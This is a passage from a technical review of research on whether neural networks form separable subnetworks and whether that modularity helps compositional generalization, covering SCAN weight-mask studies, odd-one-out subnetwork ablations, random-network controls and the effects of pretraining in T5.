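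For each task, Csordás and colleagues trained a separate transformer on all three difficulty levels, froze it, trained a mask on the easy problems and tested the masked network on the hard ones. They did this five times per task. In all five tasks, the masked network was less accurate on the hard problems than the full network and than a network with a control mask trained on every level. They conclude that hard problems depend on weights that easy problems do not use, although the same mathematical rules govern both.

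The size of the drop means little because the harder sets may contain some easy problems, although the easier sets contain no hard ones. A network could therefore fail on every hard problem and still score above zero.

Even a transformer that follows the rules may still show some drop. If hard problems require longer chains of steps, they will use weights in later layers that easy problems don't need, as with *a* × *b* × *c*. The network then fails to reuse weights because of its architecture, whatever procedure it has learned. This argument applies less to "jump twice", which takes no more steps than "walk twice".

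These results also come from particular networks. In his 2023 thesis, Csordás reports that changes to the transformer architecture considerably improved generalization on several well-known datasets. The thesis chapter covers SCAN and the Mathematics Dataset, and the changes it examines include how the network encodes word positions.

### Could a network with general rules fail the same way?

The argument that the network lacks a general rule assumes that a mask would keep such a rule if the network had one. That assumption might not hold if the network is redundant, meaning it has several ways of doing the same thing.

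Spare copies of an operation could alone explain why the mask drops many weights, but not why the pruned network fails on new combinations. Suppose a network has two complete copies of a general operation for "twice". The penalty on weights would remove one as superfluous, but the other would still repeat "jump" as well as it repeats "walk", so accuracy on "jump twice" would not fall.

A shortcut is a bigger problem. The repeater, the toy network that translates a verb into an action and copies the action if "twice" is present, could also have a direct connection from the word "jump" to a single JUMP. The complete network would still handle "jump twice" by the general rule. But the mask's training data contains "jump" only by itself, where the shortcut and the general route both give the right answer. If the mask keeps the shortcut and cuts the route from "jump" to the copying part, the pruned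 network will fail on "jump twice" even though its copying part is intact. The mask would have recreated the problem that full training was supposed to remove.

Exempting the embeddings from masking does not prevent this, because the mask can still cut the connections leading out of them. The control mask does not prevent it either, because its training data include combinations with "jump", so that mask keeps the general route.

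The length split has a similar weakness. A mask trained on outputs of up to 22 actions only has to keep the network's internal state accurate for that many steps. It might remove weights that make no difference within 22 steps but prevent small errors from building up over 40. Those weights would help produce longer outputs without detecting particular long commands. This would again be a problem of poor representation, caused this time by the pruning.

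None of this shows that the SCAN networks were redundant in the relevant way, but Csordás and colleagues did find redundancy in their own experiments. Their double-addition network contained a group of spare adders. In preliminary work on SCAN, with word embeddings the same size as Lake and Baroni's, the network had many interchangeable sets of weights between its input and hidden layers, and the masks removed that layer of weights entirely.

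This can happen because mask training gives each weight a probability of being kept, and only the last step decides which weights stay. Suppose that any one of ten weights is enough for some function, and that the mask keeps each with a probability of 0.3. At least one will be present in 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of the random masks drawn during training, so the function nearly always works. But the last step deletes every weight with a probability below 0.5, including all ten of these. Csordás and colleagues solved the problem by reducing the embeddings to 16 numbers, which is still ample for 13 words. Deleting a whole layer is easy to notice because the network then fails on the mask's own training commands. If redundancy led the last step to delete only weights needed for combinations with "jump", the failure would look just like a missing rule.

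Training several masks on the same split with different random seeds could help to tell the explanations apart. Csordás and colleagues note that where a network has redundant sets of weights, different masks will select different ones. If the network contains both a shortcut and a general route, some masks might keep the general route by chance and succeed on combinations with "jump". Csordás and colleagues found that masks agreed closely on image classifiers, but they did not measure agreement on SCAN.

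The other experiment is to start from the "jump" mask and restore only the weights needed for "jump twice". If the network has a general rule that is no longer connected to "jump", the restored weights should also help with "jump thrice" and "jump left twice". If it has separate weights for each combination, only "jump twice" should recover.

Until someone runs such tests, the drop in accuracy is good evidence against the idea that the network has only a single clean route for every verb, but weaker evidence that it has no general rule at all.

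### The search for "repeat"

The study's separable subnetworks come from its arithmetic experiments, where each mask corresponds to one operation or one pair of numbers. A SCAN mask corresponds to the training set of an entire split, which includes every word and calls for every rule, so the subnetwork it picks out is most of a SCAN solver rather than a part with its own function. We therefore don't know whether the SCAN networks had a module for each part of a command, and the experiment isn't an example of networks that have such modules but can't combine them. This means the study as a whole doesn't show that networks form modules and fail to generalize anyway, although Csordás's thesis comes close to that summary when its abstract states that the implicit modularity of neural networks "does not support compositionality".

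Lepori and colleagues raise this objection, pointing out that the SCAN experiment did not look for subnetworks that carry out specific subroutines, such as a general "repeat" operation that turns "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the networks lacked subroutines, because a mask that fails on "jump twice" might still contain a working "repeat" subnetwork, as the repeater with a shortcut shows.

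No later study seems to have carried out that search on SCAN. The earlier *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) examined whether an ordinary recurrent network trained on SCAN learns compositional structure without being constrained to. But its method analyses the vectors that encode each command, trying to describe them as symbols that fill particular roles. A network could encode "walk twice" and "run twice" with the same structure and still use different weights to carry them out.

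An experimenter could search for a "repeat" operation by training one weight mask on commands that contain "walk" without "twice", and another on commands that contain both. The weights that appear only in the second mask are candidates for the operation. The experimenter would then remove them and test the network on "run twice" and "look twice", checking that "run" and "look" alone still work. If the network has a shared "repeat" operation and no spare copy of it, all the commands with "twice" should fail. If it has a separate detector for each verb, only the "twice" commands that contain "walk" should fail.

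## Odd-one-out tasks: a subnetwork for each part of a rule

In *Break It Down* (NeurIPS 2023), Lepori and colleagues trained networks on odd-one-out puzzles whose rule has two parts, then looked for a separate subnetwork for each part, the kind of search that is missing for SCAN. They often found such subnetworks, even in networks trained from scratch. However, half of the results for their main image network do not differ significantly from those of untrained networks, and the study did not measure compositional generalization.

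### Inside and touching

The task that best shows the method is called Inside-Contact. Each image contains two shapes, and it follows the rule if one shape is inside the other and also touches it. The network sees four images and must pick the one that breaks the rule. For example:

- Image 1: a small shape inside a large one, touching its outline.
- Image 2: two different shapes in the same arrangement.
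- Image 3: another two shapes in the same arrangement.
- Image 4: a small shape inside a large one, with a gap all round it.

The answer is image 4 because its shapes do not touch. In other puzzles, the shapes in the odd image touch from outside or are completely apart.

A network could get every one of these puzzles right in at least two ways. It could check "inside" and "contact" separately and combine the results, which Lepori and colleagues call structural compositionality. It could also learn what a rule-following image looks like as a whole and reject the image that matches least.

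To tell them apart, Lepori and colleagues freeze the trained network and train a weight mask on puzzles that depend on only one part of the rule, such as "inside". They use continuous sparsification rather than the random sampling of the earlier weight-mask study. This technique multiplies each weight by σ(β*s*), where *s* is a learned number for that weight and β grows during training. If *s* is 0.1, the multiplier rises from about 0.52 when β is 1 to above 0.99 when β is 50. The mask therefore gradually shifts from scaling each weight to either keeping or removing it.

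They then use two test sets. In one, finding the odd image requires the part of the rule that the mask was trained on. In the other, it requires the other part. They test both the subnetwork by itself and the ablated network, which is what remains after removing the subnetwork. If "inside" had a perfectly separate subnetwork, the accuracies would be:

| Network | Odd image is not inside, but touches | Odd image is inside, but does not touch |
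|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 100% | 100% |
| "Inside" subnetwork alone | 100% | 25% |
| Network without the "inside" subnetwork | 25% | 100% |

Guessing among four images gives 25% accuracy. The predictions concern only the direction of the difference in accuracy between the two parts of the rule. The subnetwork should do better on its own part than on the other, and the ablated network should do worse on that part than on the other. If the network has learned only the conjunction of the two parts, ablation should hurt accuracy on both equally.

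### Other rules and the networks that learned them

The image tasks combine pairs of the properties "inside", "contact" and "number" (how many shapes an image contains). This gives two more rules, Inside-Number and Number-Contact.

The language tasks use sets of four sentences and two kinds of grammatical agreement. In subject-verb agreement, "The key to the cabinets is on the table" is correct, but replacing "is" with "are" makes it incorrect. The two parts of this rule are the subject's number and the verb's number. In reflexive agreement, a pronoun such as "themselves" has to match the noun it refers to, so the two parts are the noun's number and the pronoun's number.

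A plural subject with a plural verb is also grammatical, so Lepori and colleagues made separate singular and plural versions of these tasks. In the singular version of subject-verb agreement, three sentences have a singular subject and verb, and in the fourth either the subject or the verb is plural. A network could solve this by checking only whether the subject and verb match in number, without treating the number of each as a separate requirement. Removing information about either one's number would then prevent the comparison and hurt performance on both test sets, so the ablation test can detect this strategy too.

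For images they used ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and Wide ResNet50, which has more units in each layer. For sentences they used BERT-Small, a small transformer. They also tried ViT, a transformer for images, but excluded it because it did not exceed 90% accuracy on any task with any training settings they tried. There is little reason to look for the parts of a solution in a network that has not learned the task. The same concern applies to one of the ResNet50 networks trained on Inside-Contact, which reached only 75.9% accuracy.

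### Results by task

The results generally went in the predicted direction, but their strength varied a lot between tasks. Lepori and colleagues compared them with results from randomly initialized networks, whose weights still have their random starting values:

| Network | Rule | Part | Distinguishable from a random network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Inside-Contact | inside | no |
| ResNet50 | Inside-Contact | contact | no |
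| ResNet50 | Inside-Number | inside | yes |
| ResNet50 | Inside-Number | number | yes |
| ResNet50 | Number-Contact | contact | yes |
| ResNet50 | Number-Contact | number | no |
| BERT-Small | subject-verb and reflexive agreement | both parts | yes |

Inside-Number gives the best evidence among the image tasks. Removing the "inside" subnetwork hurts performance on "inside" more than on "number", and removing the "number" subnetwork does the reverse. This rules out the explanation that one property is simply easier to damage, because that property would then be hurt more whichever subnetwork was removed.

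Number-Contact doesn't show this reversal. Removing the "contact" subnetwork hurts "contact" selectively, but there is little sign of a separate "number" subnetwork. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network computes "contact" in a small, modular subnetwork and spreads the computation of "number" over more of its weights. But in two of the three networks, the "contact" mask keeps more weights than the "number" mask, which doesn't support calling the "contact" subnetwork small. Networks trained on Inside-Number do have a separable "number" subnetwork, so a network doesn't have to count shapes diffusely.

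Another possible explanation for the Number-Contact results is that almost any damage to the network affects "contact" more than "number", because deciding whether two shapes touch can depend on a narrow gap. Removing the "contact" subnetwork would then look selective, while removing the "number" subnetwork would hurt both properties or even hurt "contact" more.

Wide ResNet50 showed broadly similar patterns, but the effect of ablation was significant at the 5% level in only two of six cases. Separate subnetworks seem common enough in these networks to be worth measuring, but training on a two-part rule does not reliably produce them.

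### Finding a subnetwork in random weights

The comparison with random networks is necessary because a mask can find a working subnetwork in weights that have never been trained. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, explain why with a counting argument. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability *q* of happening to solve a task, and there are *S* subnetworks, the probability that none of them solves it is roughly

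(1 − *q*)^*S*.

Suppose *q* is one in 100,000. Ten weights give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subnetworks, and the probability that none works is about 99%. With 20 weights there are over a million subnetworks, and the probability falls to about 0.003%. The calculation is approximate because subnetworks share weights and so are not independent. But a real network has millions of weights, and therefore far more subnetworks.

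Ramanujan and colleagues also found such a subnetwork in practice. It was part of a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, and it classified photographs as well as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found similar subnetworks for translation. Using fixed, pretrained word vectors and masks over one layer of random weights, they reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one benchmark. Training the mask may therefore be enough to produce a subnetwork that is said to be "inside" a network.

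The ablation result is therefore more informative than the subnetwork's own accuracy. If the mask has assembled a function that the trained network never used, we would not expect removing those weights to hurt performance on "inside" more than on "contact".

But even an ablation can give a misleading difference in accuracy. The image networks turn each image into a vector and pick the image whose vector is least similar to the others. An untrained network can do this to some extent, because similar-looking images tend to produce similar vectors even when the weights are random. If an extra shape changes an image more than a narrow gap does, an untrained network will find the odd image more often for "number" than for "contact". So after a supposed "contact" subnetwork is removed, the remaining random weights could still show the predicted difference, with higher accuracy on "number" than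 on "contact". The random-network control estimates how much of the effect arises this way.

For the control, Lepori and colleagues trained masks on randomly initialized networks, using the settings they had chosen to make the effect of ablation as large as possible in the trained networks. This gives the trained networks an advantage, so passing the control is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Both parts of Inside-Contact failed despite this advantage, which makes their failure more serious.

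Later work on other methods confirms that this kind of control is still needed, because untrained networks can appear highly structured or almost unstructured depending on the method. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) studied methods that break a model's internal activity into features and score how well a verbal description predicts when each feature is active. Trained and randomized models got similar scores, well above a baseline designed to score at chance. By contrast, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features directly in the dimensions of three language models' internal vectors. It found 0, 0 and 11 in the untrained versions, and attributes the remaining signal to similarities between input vectors that survive random weights.

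### Removing random parts of a trained network

One ability of a trained network may simply be more fragile than another. An experimenter can test for this by removing other weights from the same network and seeing whether the same ability suffers, but not by using a random network.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, included such a control. Circuit probing trains a mask so that the outputs of one part of a transformer fall into groups according to some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In GPT2-Small, an early language model, removing the circuit for this property made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are". They also removed five random sets of neurons from outside the circuit, each as large as the circuit, and performance did not suffer, so the circuit's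 effect on agreement was not just due to its size.

The same study shows why a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence of what the removed part did. A small transformer learned to compute *a*² + *b* (the remainder after division by 113), which does not require *b*². Circuit probing correctly found almost no sign of *b*², with an accuracy of 54.9% where chance is 50%. Yet removing the weights selected in the search for *b*² destroyed the model's performance. A mask trained to find something the network does not compute can therefore select weights that are essential to its performance. This supports comparing two test sets, as the odd-one-out study does, instead of only measuring the drop in accuracy.

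### Separate parts may still be templates

Even a perfect score on the odd-one-out test would not prove that a network has a general "inside" part. Consider a network with three detectors, one for each kind of image that breaks the Inside-Contact rule:

- Detector A responds to shapes that touch from outside.
- Detector B responds to one shape inside another with a gap between them.
- Detector C responds to shapes that are completely apart.

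A mask trained on "inside" would keep A and C and drop B. That subnetwork would find odd images in which the shapes touch from outside and miss those with a gap. The ablated network, with only B left, would do the opposite. Both predictions would hold perfectly, although no part of the network checks "inside" in general.

A third kind of puzzle, in which the odd image has its shapes completely apart, would distinguish the two networks. A network that checks the two properties separately should still solve these puzzles without its "inside" part, because its "contact" part can detect that the shapes don't touch. The network with three detectors would fail, because the mask for "inside" also removes detector C. The standard pair of test sets measures specialization, while these puzzles would show whether each part works regardless of the other property.

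The odd-one-out study trains a separate network for each rule, so it does not test whether a network reuses the same subnetwork across tasks. For example, the "contact" subnetworks for Inside-Contact and Number-Contact belong to different networks, so they cannot share weights.

The circuit-probing study does test reuse. Lepori and colleagues trained one small transformer on two arithmetic tasks with the same three input numbers. Task 1 needs the remainder of *a* divided by 29 and the remainder of *b* divided by 31. Task 2 needs the same remainder of *a*, together with the remainder of *c* divided by 23. They looked for the circuit behind each remainder, using one task at a time, and then measured accuracy on both tasks without it:

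| Circuit removed | Task used to find it | Accuracy on Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| remainder of *a* | Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| remainder of *a* | Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| remainder of *b* | Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| remainder of *c* | Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

The circuit for *a* is necessary for both tasks, whichever task was used to find it, as expected if the transformer reuses it. The circuits for *b* and *c* are only partly separate, since removing either one also greatly reduces performance on the task that doesn't need it. The two circuits differed in only one of the attention block's weight matrices, and the ablations were confined to that matrix.

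This result supports reuse more than the double-addition result does, but here the network receives *a* at the same input position in both tasks. That fits Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that sharing depends heavily on where the inputs and outputs are.

### A compositional system that fails anyway

Lepori and colleagues did not test whether networks with more separable parts do better on new combinations, and they leave the relation between structural compositionality and compositional generalization to future work. They argue for measuring the two separately because a compositional system can still fail a test of generalization. For example, a compositional system with a strong prior for red could mistake a blue circle for a red one.

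Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that 99% of the objects the system has seen were red and 1% were blue, and that the only blue ones were squares. It now sees a blue circle in poor light. The colour signal it receives has a probability of 0.9 if the object is blue and 0.05 if it is red. By Bayes' rule, the system weighs each colour by how common it is and how well it explains the signal:

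blue: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009

red: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

The probability of blue is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15, which leaves about 0.85 for red. Suppose the shape part gives a circle a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the colour and shape probabilities gives about 0.76 for a red circle and 0.14 for a blue one, so the system answers "red circle". If red and blue had started out equally likely, the same calculation would give about 0.85 for a blue circle. The system combines colour with shape in the same way in both cases, and only the starting probabilities for colour differ.

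A better-designed test could detect what went wrong by comparing blue squares, which the system has seen before, with blue circles, which it has not. This system would call both red because its colour judgement does not depend on shape, which would show that its trouble is with blue in general rather than with new combinations. A system that had memorized whole objects might get the squares right and only the circles wrong.

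*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point using a distinction from linguistics between competence (having an ability) and performance (displaying it). A young child may understand that hidden objects still exist but be too distracted to show it. Similarly, a network may have suitable representations that a later part of it does not use. The paper cites a transformer trained by Kobayashi and colleagues in 2024 whose internal activity contained the hidden variables needed for a task, but which failed on out-of-distribution examples. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that received those variables explicitly.

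This defence can excuse any failure. If a network counts as compositional because of its structure, and every error can be blamed on strong expectations or a later layer that fails to use that structure, then finding the structure doesn't help us predict what the network will do. Vegner and colleagues themselves warn that having decomposable representations does not guarantee that a network uses them systematically. Lippl and Stachenfeld, in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, likewise note that it is unclear when such representations lead to correct behaviour on new combinations, and develop a theory of how this depends on the training data.

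Defining compositionality by behaviour would not solve the problem. If a network counted as compositional only when it handled new combinations, the claim that compositional networks generalize would be true by definition, whereas a structural definition at least lets experiments test it.

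## Pretraining: more modular language models, and whether they generalize better

Lepori and colleagues repeated their odd-one-out experiments with pretrained networks, which had learned from other material before training on the puzzles. Pretraining made the language networks more modular but made no visible difference to the image networks. Other researchers have found that pretraining helps networks handle some new combinations, mainly those that only require substituting one word for another. No study seems to have measured both modularity and generalization in the same networks with and without pretraining, and the details of the generalization results make it doubtful that the extra modularity causes the better generalization.

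### BERT-Small and ResNet50 with a head start

A language model like BERT first learns to predict missing words in a large amount of text, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains it on another task, starting from the pretrained weights instead of random ones. Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned a published pretrained BERT-Small on the agreement puzzles and searched for subnetworks as before.

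In the language tasks, removing a subnetwork affected one part of the rule more selectively in pretrained networks than in networks trained from scratch. The study plots these differences without stating their values, but it lists the size of every mask. On singular subject-verb agreement, the masks kept about 1.7 million weights on average in the networks trained from scratch and about 175,000 in the pretrained ones. On the plural version, the averages were about 200,000 and 52,000. A small subnetwork is easier to remove without damaging anything else, so the smaller masks may explain part of the cleaner separation. However, in one pretrained network, the masks for the number of a reflexive pronoun kept about half of the weights, compared with less than 8% in the networks trained from scratch.

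The pretrained networks' results also varied less between random seeds, perhaps partly because these networks all started from the same published weights, while each network trained from scratch started from different random weights. Testing whether pretraining reliably produces modular networks would require repeating the pretraining itself several times.

The comparison is weaker for singular reflexive agreement. All three networks trained from scratch got every test puzzle right, but two of the three pretrained networks got only 65.5% and 63.5% right, so any measure of their modularity on this task is hard to interpret.

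For the image networks, Lepori and colleagues pretrained ResNet50 with SimCLR. This method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar vectors. They saw no obvious trend in modularity, although all nine pretrained networks solved their puzzles with at least 99.5% accuracy.

The two kinds of pretraining differ too much for this to be good evidence that pretraining helps modularity in language but not in vision. BERT-Small learned from ordinary text, where predicting "is" or "are" requires identifying whether the subject is singular or plural, so it may have learned the parts of the agreement rule before training on any puzzles. SimCLR used only images from the puzzles' own training sets, and its objective doesn't require detecting whether one shape is inside another or touches it. The difference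 may come from whether pretraining required the same functions as the later task.

Other studies of modularity compare trained models with randomly initialized ones. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) found that the best individual units in two pretrained language models, T5 and Switch Transformer, predicted particular functions much better than the best units in randomly initialized versions of the same models. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) used the same kind of baseline for an image transformer and the language model Mistral 7B. Because a random network has learned nothing, this comparison can show that training produces specialization, but not that pretraining produces more of it than training on the task alone.

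### T5 on SCAN

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretraining helps on SCAN. They fine-tuned T5, a family of transformers pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text, in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion weights. They also trained the smallest T5 from scratch.

| Withheld from training | Small, no pretraining | Small | Large | 11 billion |
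|---|---|---|---|---|
| combinations with "jump" | 1.4% | 84.1% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| combinations with "turn left" | 45.7% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 87.9% |
| "around right" | 5.3% | 31.8% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| long outputs | 19.4% | 10.9% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| as many rule combinations as possible | 0.9% | 6.9% | 10.1% | 9.1% |

The last row averages the three "maximum compound divergence" (MCD) splits. Daniel Keysers and colleagues developed these in 2020 because the original SCAN splits each leave something different out of training, and networks often rank differently from one split to another. An MCD split treats each rule of the grammar as an atom and each combination of rules as a compound. It keeps the atoms about equally common in training and test, while making the compounds as different as possible. Failure on such a split therefore can't be attributed to an unfamiliar word or rule.

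*Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (Jiang and Bansal, 2021) gives an example from the first MCD split. The training commands include "jump around left thrice" and "jump opposite left twice", but none contain "around left twice". The network has to take the meaning of "around left" from the first command and the meaning of "twice" from the second. Jiang and Bansal's transformer, which stores a word's grammatical role separately from the action it names, scored 95.8% on the "jump" split but only 7.7% on this one.

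"Jump around left twice" requires eight repetitions of a left turn followed by a jump, but the network sometimes produced the twelve repetitions that belong to "thrice", stopped after eleven, or produced the actions for "jump opposite left twice". Jiang and Bansal conclude that it had learned whole phrases such as "jump opposite left thrice" as single units, and answered an unfamiliar phrase with the actions for a similar one. So a network can substitute "jump" for "walk" almost perfectly without having a general operation for "twice".

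Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps a lot with "jump" but little with MCD because it places similar words close together in the network's internal space, which makes it easy to treat "jump" like "walk". T5 therefore largely avoids the isolated vector for "jump" that Lake and Baroni found in their network. This explains the first row of the table better than new modules do, because better word vectors would let an existing part process "jump" whether or not pretraining changed how the network divides its functions.

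On long outputs, however, the small T5 did better without pretraining, and the three largest pretrained models did worse than the two smaller ones. On CFQ, a larger dataset in which networks translate questions into database queries, pretraining raised the small T5's accuracy on MCD splits from 21.4% to 28.0%, and the 11-billion-weight model reached 40.9%. But these gains were limited to lengths that occurred in training. Furrer and colleagues leave open whether pretraining harms a network's ability to build longer outputs from familiar pieces.

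### Words the model already knew

Another possible explanation for T5's success with "jump" is its pretraining data. SCAN's training set leaves out combinations with "jump", but the web pages on which T5 was pretrained almost certainly contain the word in many kinds of phrase.

*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) tests how much exposure to words during pretraining matters, using COGS, a dataset in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The training set might contain "hedgehog" only as a subject, as in "The hedgehog ate the cake", while the test set has it as an object, as in "The girl saw the hedgehog". But T5 must have already been trained on sentences with "hedgehog" as an object during pretraining.

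Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the withheld words in two ways. In one experiment, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining text. In the other, they added new tokens (the units of text a language model processes), each with a new vector. T5's overall accuracy fell from 83% to 64–69% with invented strings and to 6–32% with new tokens.

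They also tested the replacement words in the same role as in training, with sentences such as "The hedgehog ate the donut". This helps distinguish difficulty with unfamiliar words from difficulty with new combinations. The table covers only the test sentences that put a word in a new role, not those with new sentence structures.

| Withheld words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| original English words | 97.3% | 96.3% |
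| invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| new tokens, random vectors | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| new tokens, average of existing vectors | 37.9% | 7.0% |
| new tokens, unused vectors | 40.4% | 6.8% |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse in new roles than in familiar ones. The drop in performance from the original words therefore seems to come mostly from trouble with unfamiliar words, which T5 has to read and reproduce in several pieces, rather than from difficulty combining them. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different sentences, but it makes the overall drop weaker evidence against T5's compositional ability.

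When new tokens had random vectors, T5 handled them about as well as invented strings in familiar roles, but its accuracy fell by more than half in new roles. About 97% of its answers contained at least one new token, so an inability to produce them doesn't explain the drop. Kim and colleagues argue that a network with fully general rules would not be so sensitive to how a word is introduced. Once it had learned the meaning of a sentence with the new word as subject, it should also understand the word as object.

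The test is supposed to show whether a learner that knows "John saw Mary" can understand "Mary saw John" without help. Kim and colleagues argue that having read thousands of sentences of both kinds counts as help, even if T5 has only read ordinary text and still has to learn to translate it into formulas.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and again found that replacing the words greatly reduced the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining. The same problem should affect SCAN's "jump" split but not the MCD splits, which don't depend on withholding a particular word.

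### More pretraining, worse generalization

Kim and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining while keeping the architecture the same, which makes this the most useful experiment for the question of modularity. They pretrained the small T5 on between one million and one billion tokens of Wikipedia, and compared these networks with one that had no pretraining and with the published T5, which was pretrained on about a trillion tokens. All of the networks had to process new tokens in COGS.

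Without pretraining, the network got 75% right. Accuracy fell to 52% with 50 million tokens of pretraining, then rose to 79% with 100 million and was 72% with a billion. The published model got only 28%. Kim and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that performance worsens as the amount of data grows, but the trend is uneven and the correlation is weak (−0.29, *p* = 0.07).

They also report that the gap between familiar and new roles grows with pretraining, but this trend depends largely on the published model. Its gap was 48 percentage points, while every other network's was between 2 and 8. The published model was also trained on general web pages instead of Wikipedia, so the amount of text may not be the only cause of its larger gap.

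The experiment still shows that pretraining can improve or worsen compositional generalization. It raised the small T5's accuracy from 1.4% to 84.1% on SCAN's "jump" split, but when COGS used new tokens, a network starting from the same published weights did far worse than one with no pretraining. If pretraining made both networks more modular, then greater modularity accompanied better generalization in one case and worse generalization in the other.

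### What newer models do with new words and structures

SCAN has been public since 2017, so current language models may have seen its commands and answers. The 2024 review *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that many transformers now score highly on datasets for compositional generalization. It also notes that accuracy on new sentence structures can keep rising long after accuracy on familiar ones has levelled off, so researchers who stop training early may underestimate a network. However, *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, by Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, compares a COGS task that models generally solve with another on which no current model makes any progress.

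Newer tests try to avoid the exposure problem. *RELIC* (2025) generates new artificial grammars and asks models which strings belong to them. There are so many possible grammars that a model is very unlikely to have seen a given one before. *DecompSR* (2025) tests spatial reasoning with stories in English and in invented words. The prompt pairs examples in both languages, and the model has to infer from them what the invented words mean.

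| Model | Reasoning steps | English | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 99% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 29% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 1 | 99% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 65% | 34% |

Both models are from OpenAI, and o4-mini reasons at length before it answers. Most of the accuracy loss from invented words appears at one step, when there is no chain of relations to combine. At five steps, o4-mini keeps about two thirds of its one-step accuracy in either language. Learning the words seems to be a large part of the difficulty, as with Kim and colleagues' invented strings.

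More recent models still have this problem. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 on adjectives such as "asleep", which English speakers avoid putting before a noun, as in "the asleep child". The models followed this pattern for familiar adjectives but did not extend it to invented ones. They may not have recognized the invented words as adjectives of this type. In another experiment in the study, models interpreted invented nouns correctly from context, so they don't fail with every new word.

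Test scores are harder to relate to modules when a model reasons before answering. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model apply the same weights repeatedly, so its score no longer depends only on what it can combine in a single pass. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Claude, Anthropic's language model, on questions about sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On hard questions about deeply nested but plausible sentences, Claude scored 18.0% without extended reasoning and 58.8% with it.

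Training on other artificial languages can also produce near-perfect scores on SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on the full task for a system trained on randomly generated grammars, without any SCAN examples. But this kind of training may still expose a model to the structures it is tested on, even if the words differ. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) examined a later model by Lake and Baroni that trained on 100,000 small language-learning problems. In 179 of 200 validation problems, the combination of operations had already occurred in training if the names of the words and colours are ignored. The model could have memorized the combination and inferred only which word stood for which operation.

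### Cause, by-product or irrelevant

Suppose that pretraining did raise both modularity and compositional generalization in the same networks. There would be at least three explanations:

- Modularity is a cause. Pretraining creates separate parts, and the network uses them in new combinations.
- Modularity is a by-product. Pretraining gives the network better representations of words, which make its functions easier to separate and also make new combinations easier.
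- Modularity is irrelevant. Pretraining affects the two properties in unrelated ways, and they rise together only because both depend on pretraining.

Modularity could still predict generalization under the last two explanations, if the comparison includes networks with different amounts of pretraining. For example, three networks without pretraining might have modularity scores of 20, 30 and 40 and all get about half of the new combinations right, while three pretrained networks might have scores of 60, 70 and 80 and all get about 90% right. Modularity would then predict generalization across all six networks but not within either group, so the score wouldn't help a researcher choose between two pretrained models. The researcher could also predict the difference between the groups just by knowing which networks were pretrained.

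Properties of the pretraining data may well predict compositional generalization better than modularity does. CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports that frequencies in CLIP's pretraining data accurately predict its performance on combinations of objects that never occur together in that data. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on a synthetic dataset fell steadily as the test moved from pairings seen in training to unseen ones. A measure of modularity would be worth using only if it improved on predictions made from the data.

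Lepori and colleagues measured modularity with and without pretraining, and Kim and colleagues tested new combinations at eight levels of pretraining, but neither study did both. A proper comparison would train many networks at each level of pretraining, search each one for subnetworks, and test it on combinations that pretraining could not have revealed. If the more modular networks generalized better among those with the same pretraining, the amount of pretraining could not explain the difference. The search should also check whether subnetworks are reused, for example by comparing the weights used to identify "hedgehog" as an object with those used for "cat".

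That would still be a correlation, so the next step would be to change one thing at a time. An experimenter could copy only T5's pretrained word vectors into a network with otherwise random weights and train it on SCAN's "jump" split. If this network did nearly as well as the fully pretrained T5, the word vectors would explain most of the gain, which would then not depend on any modules in the pretrained layers. To test modularity, the experimenter could keep the pretraining the same and add a training penalty that encourages separate subnetworks.

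A single modularity score for the whole network is unlikely to be enough. Starting from the same pretrained weights, the largest T5 gets 98% on "jump" and 2% on long outputs, so one score for those weights cannot predict both results. A useful measure would have to cover the functions that each test requires and whether they still work in the new combinations.

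## Transformers that fail while a part of them generalizes

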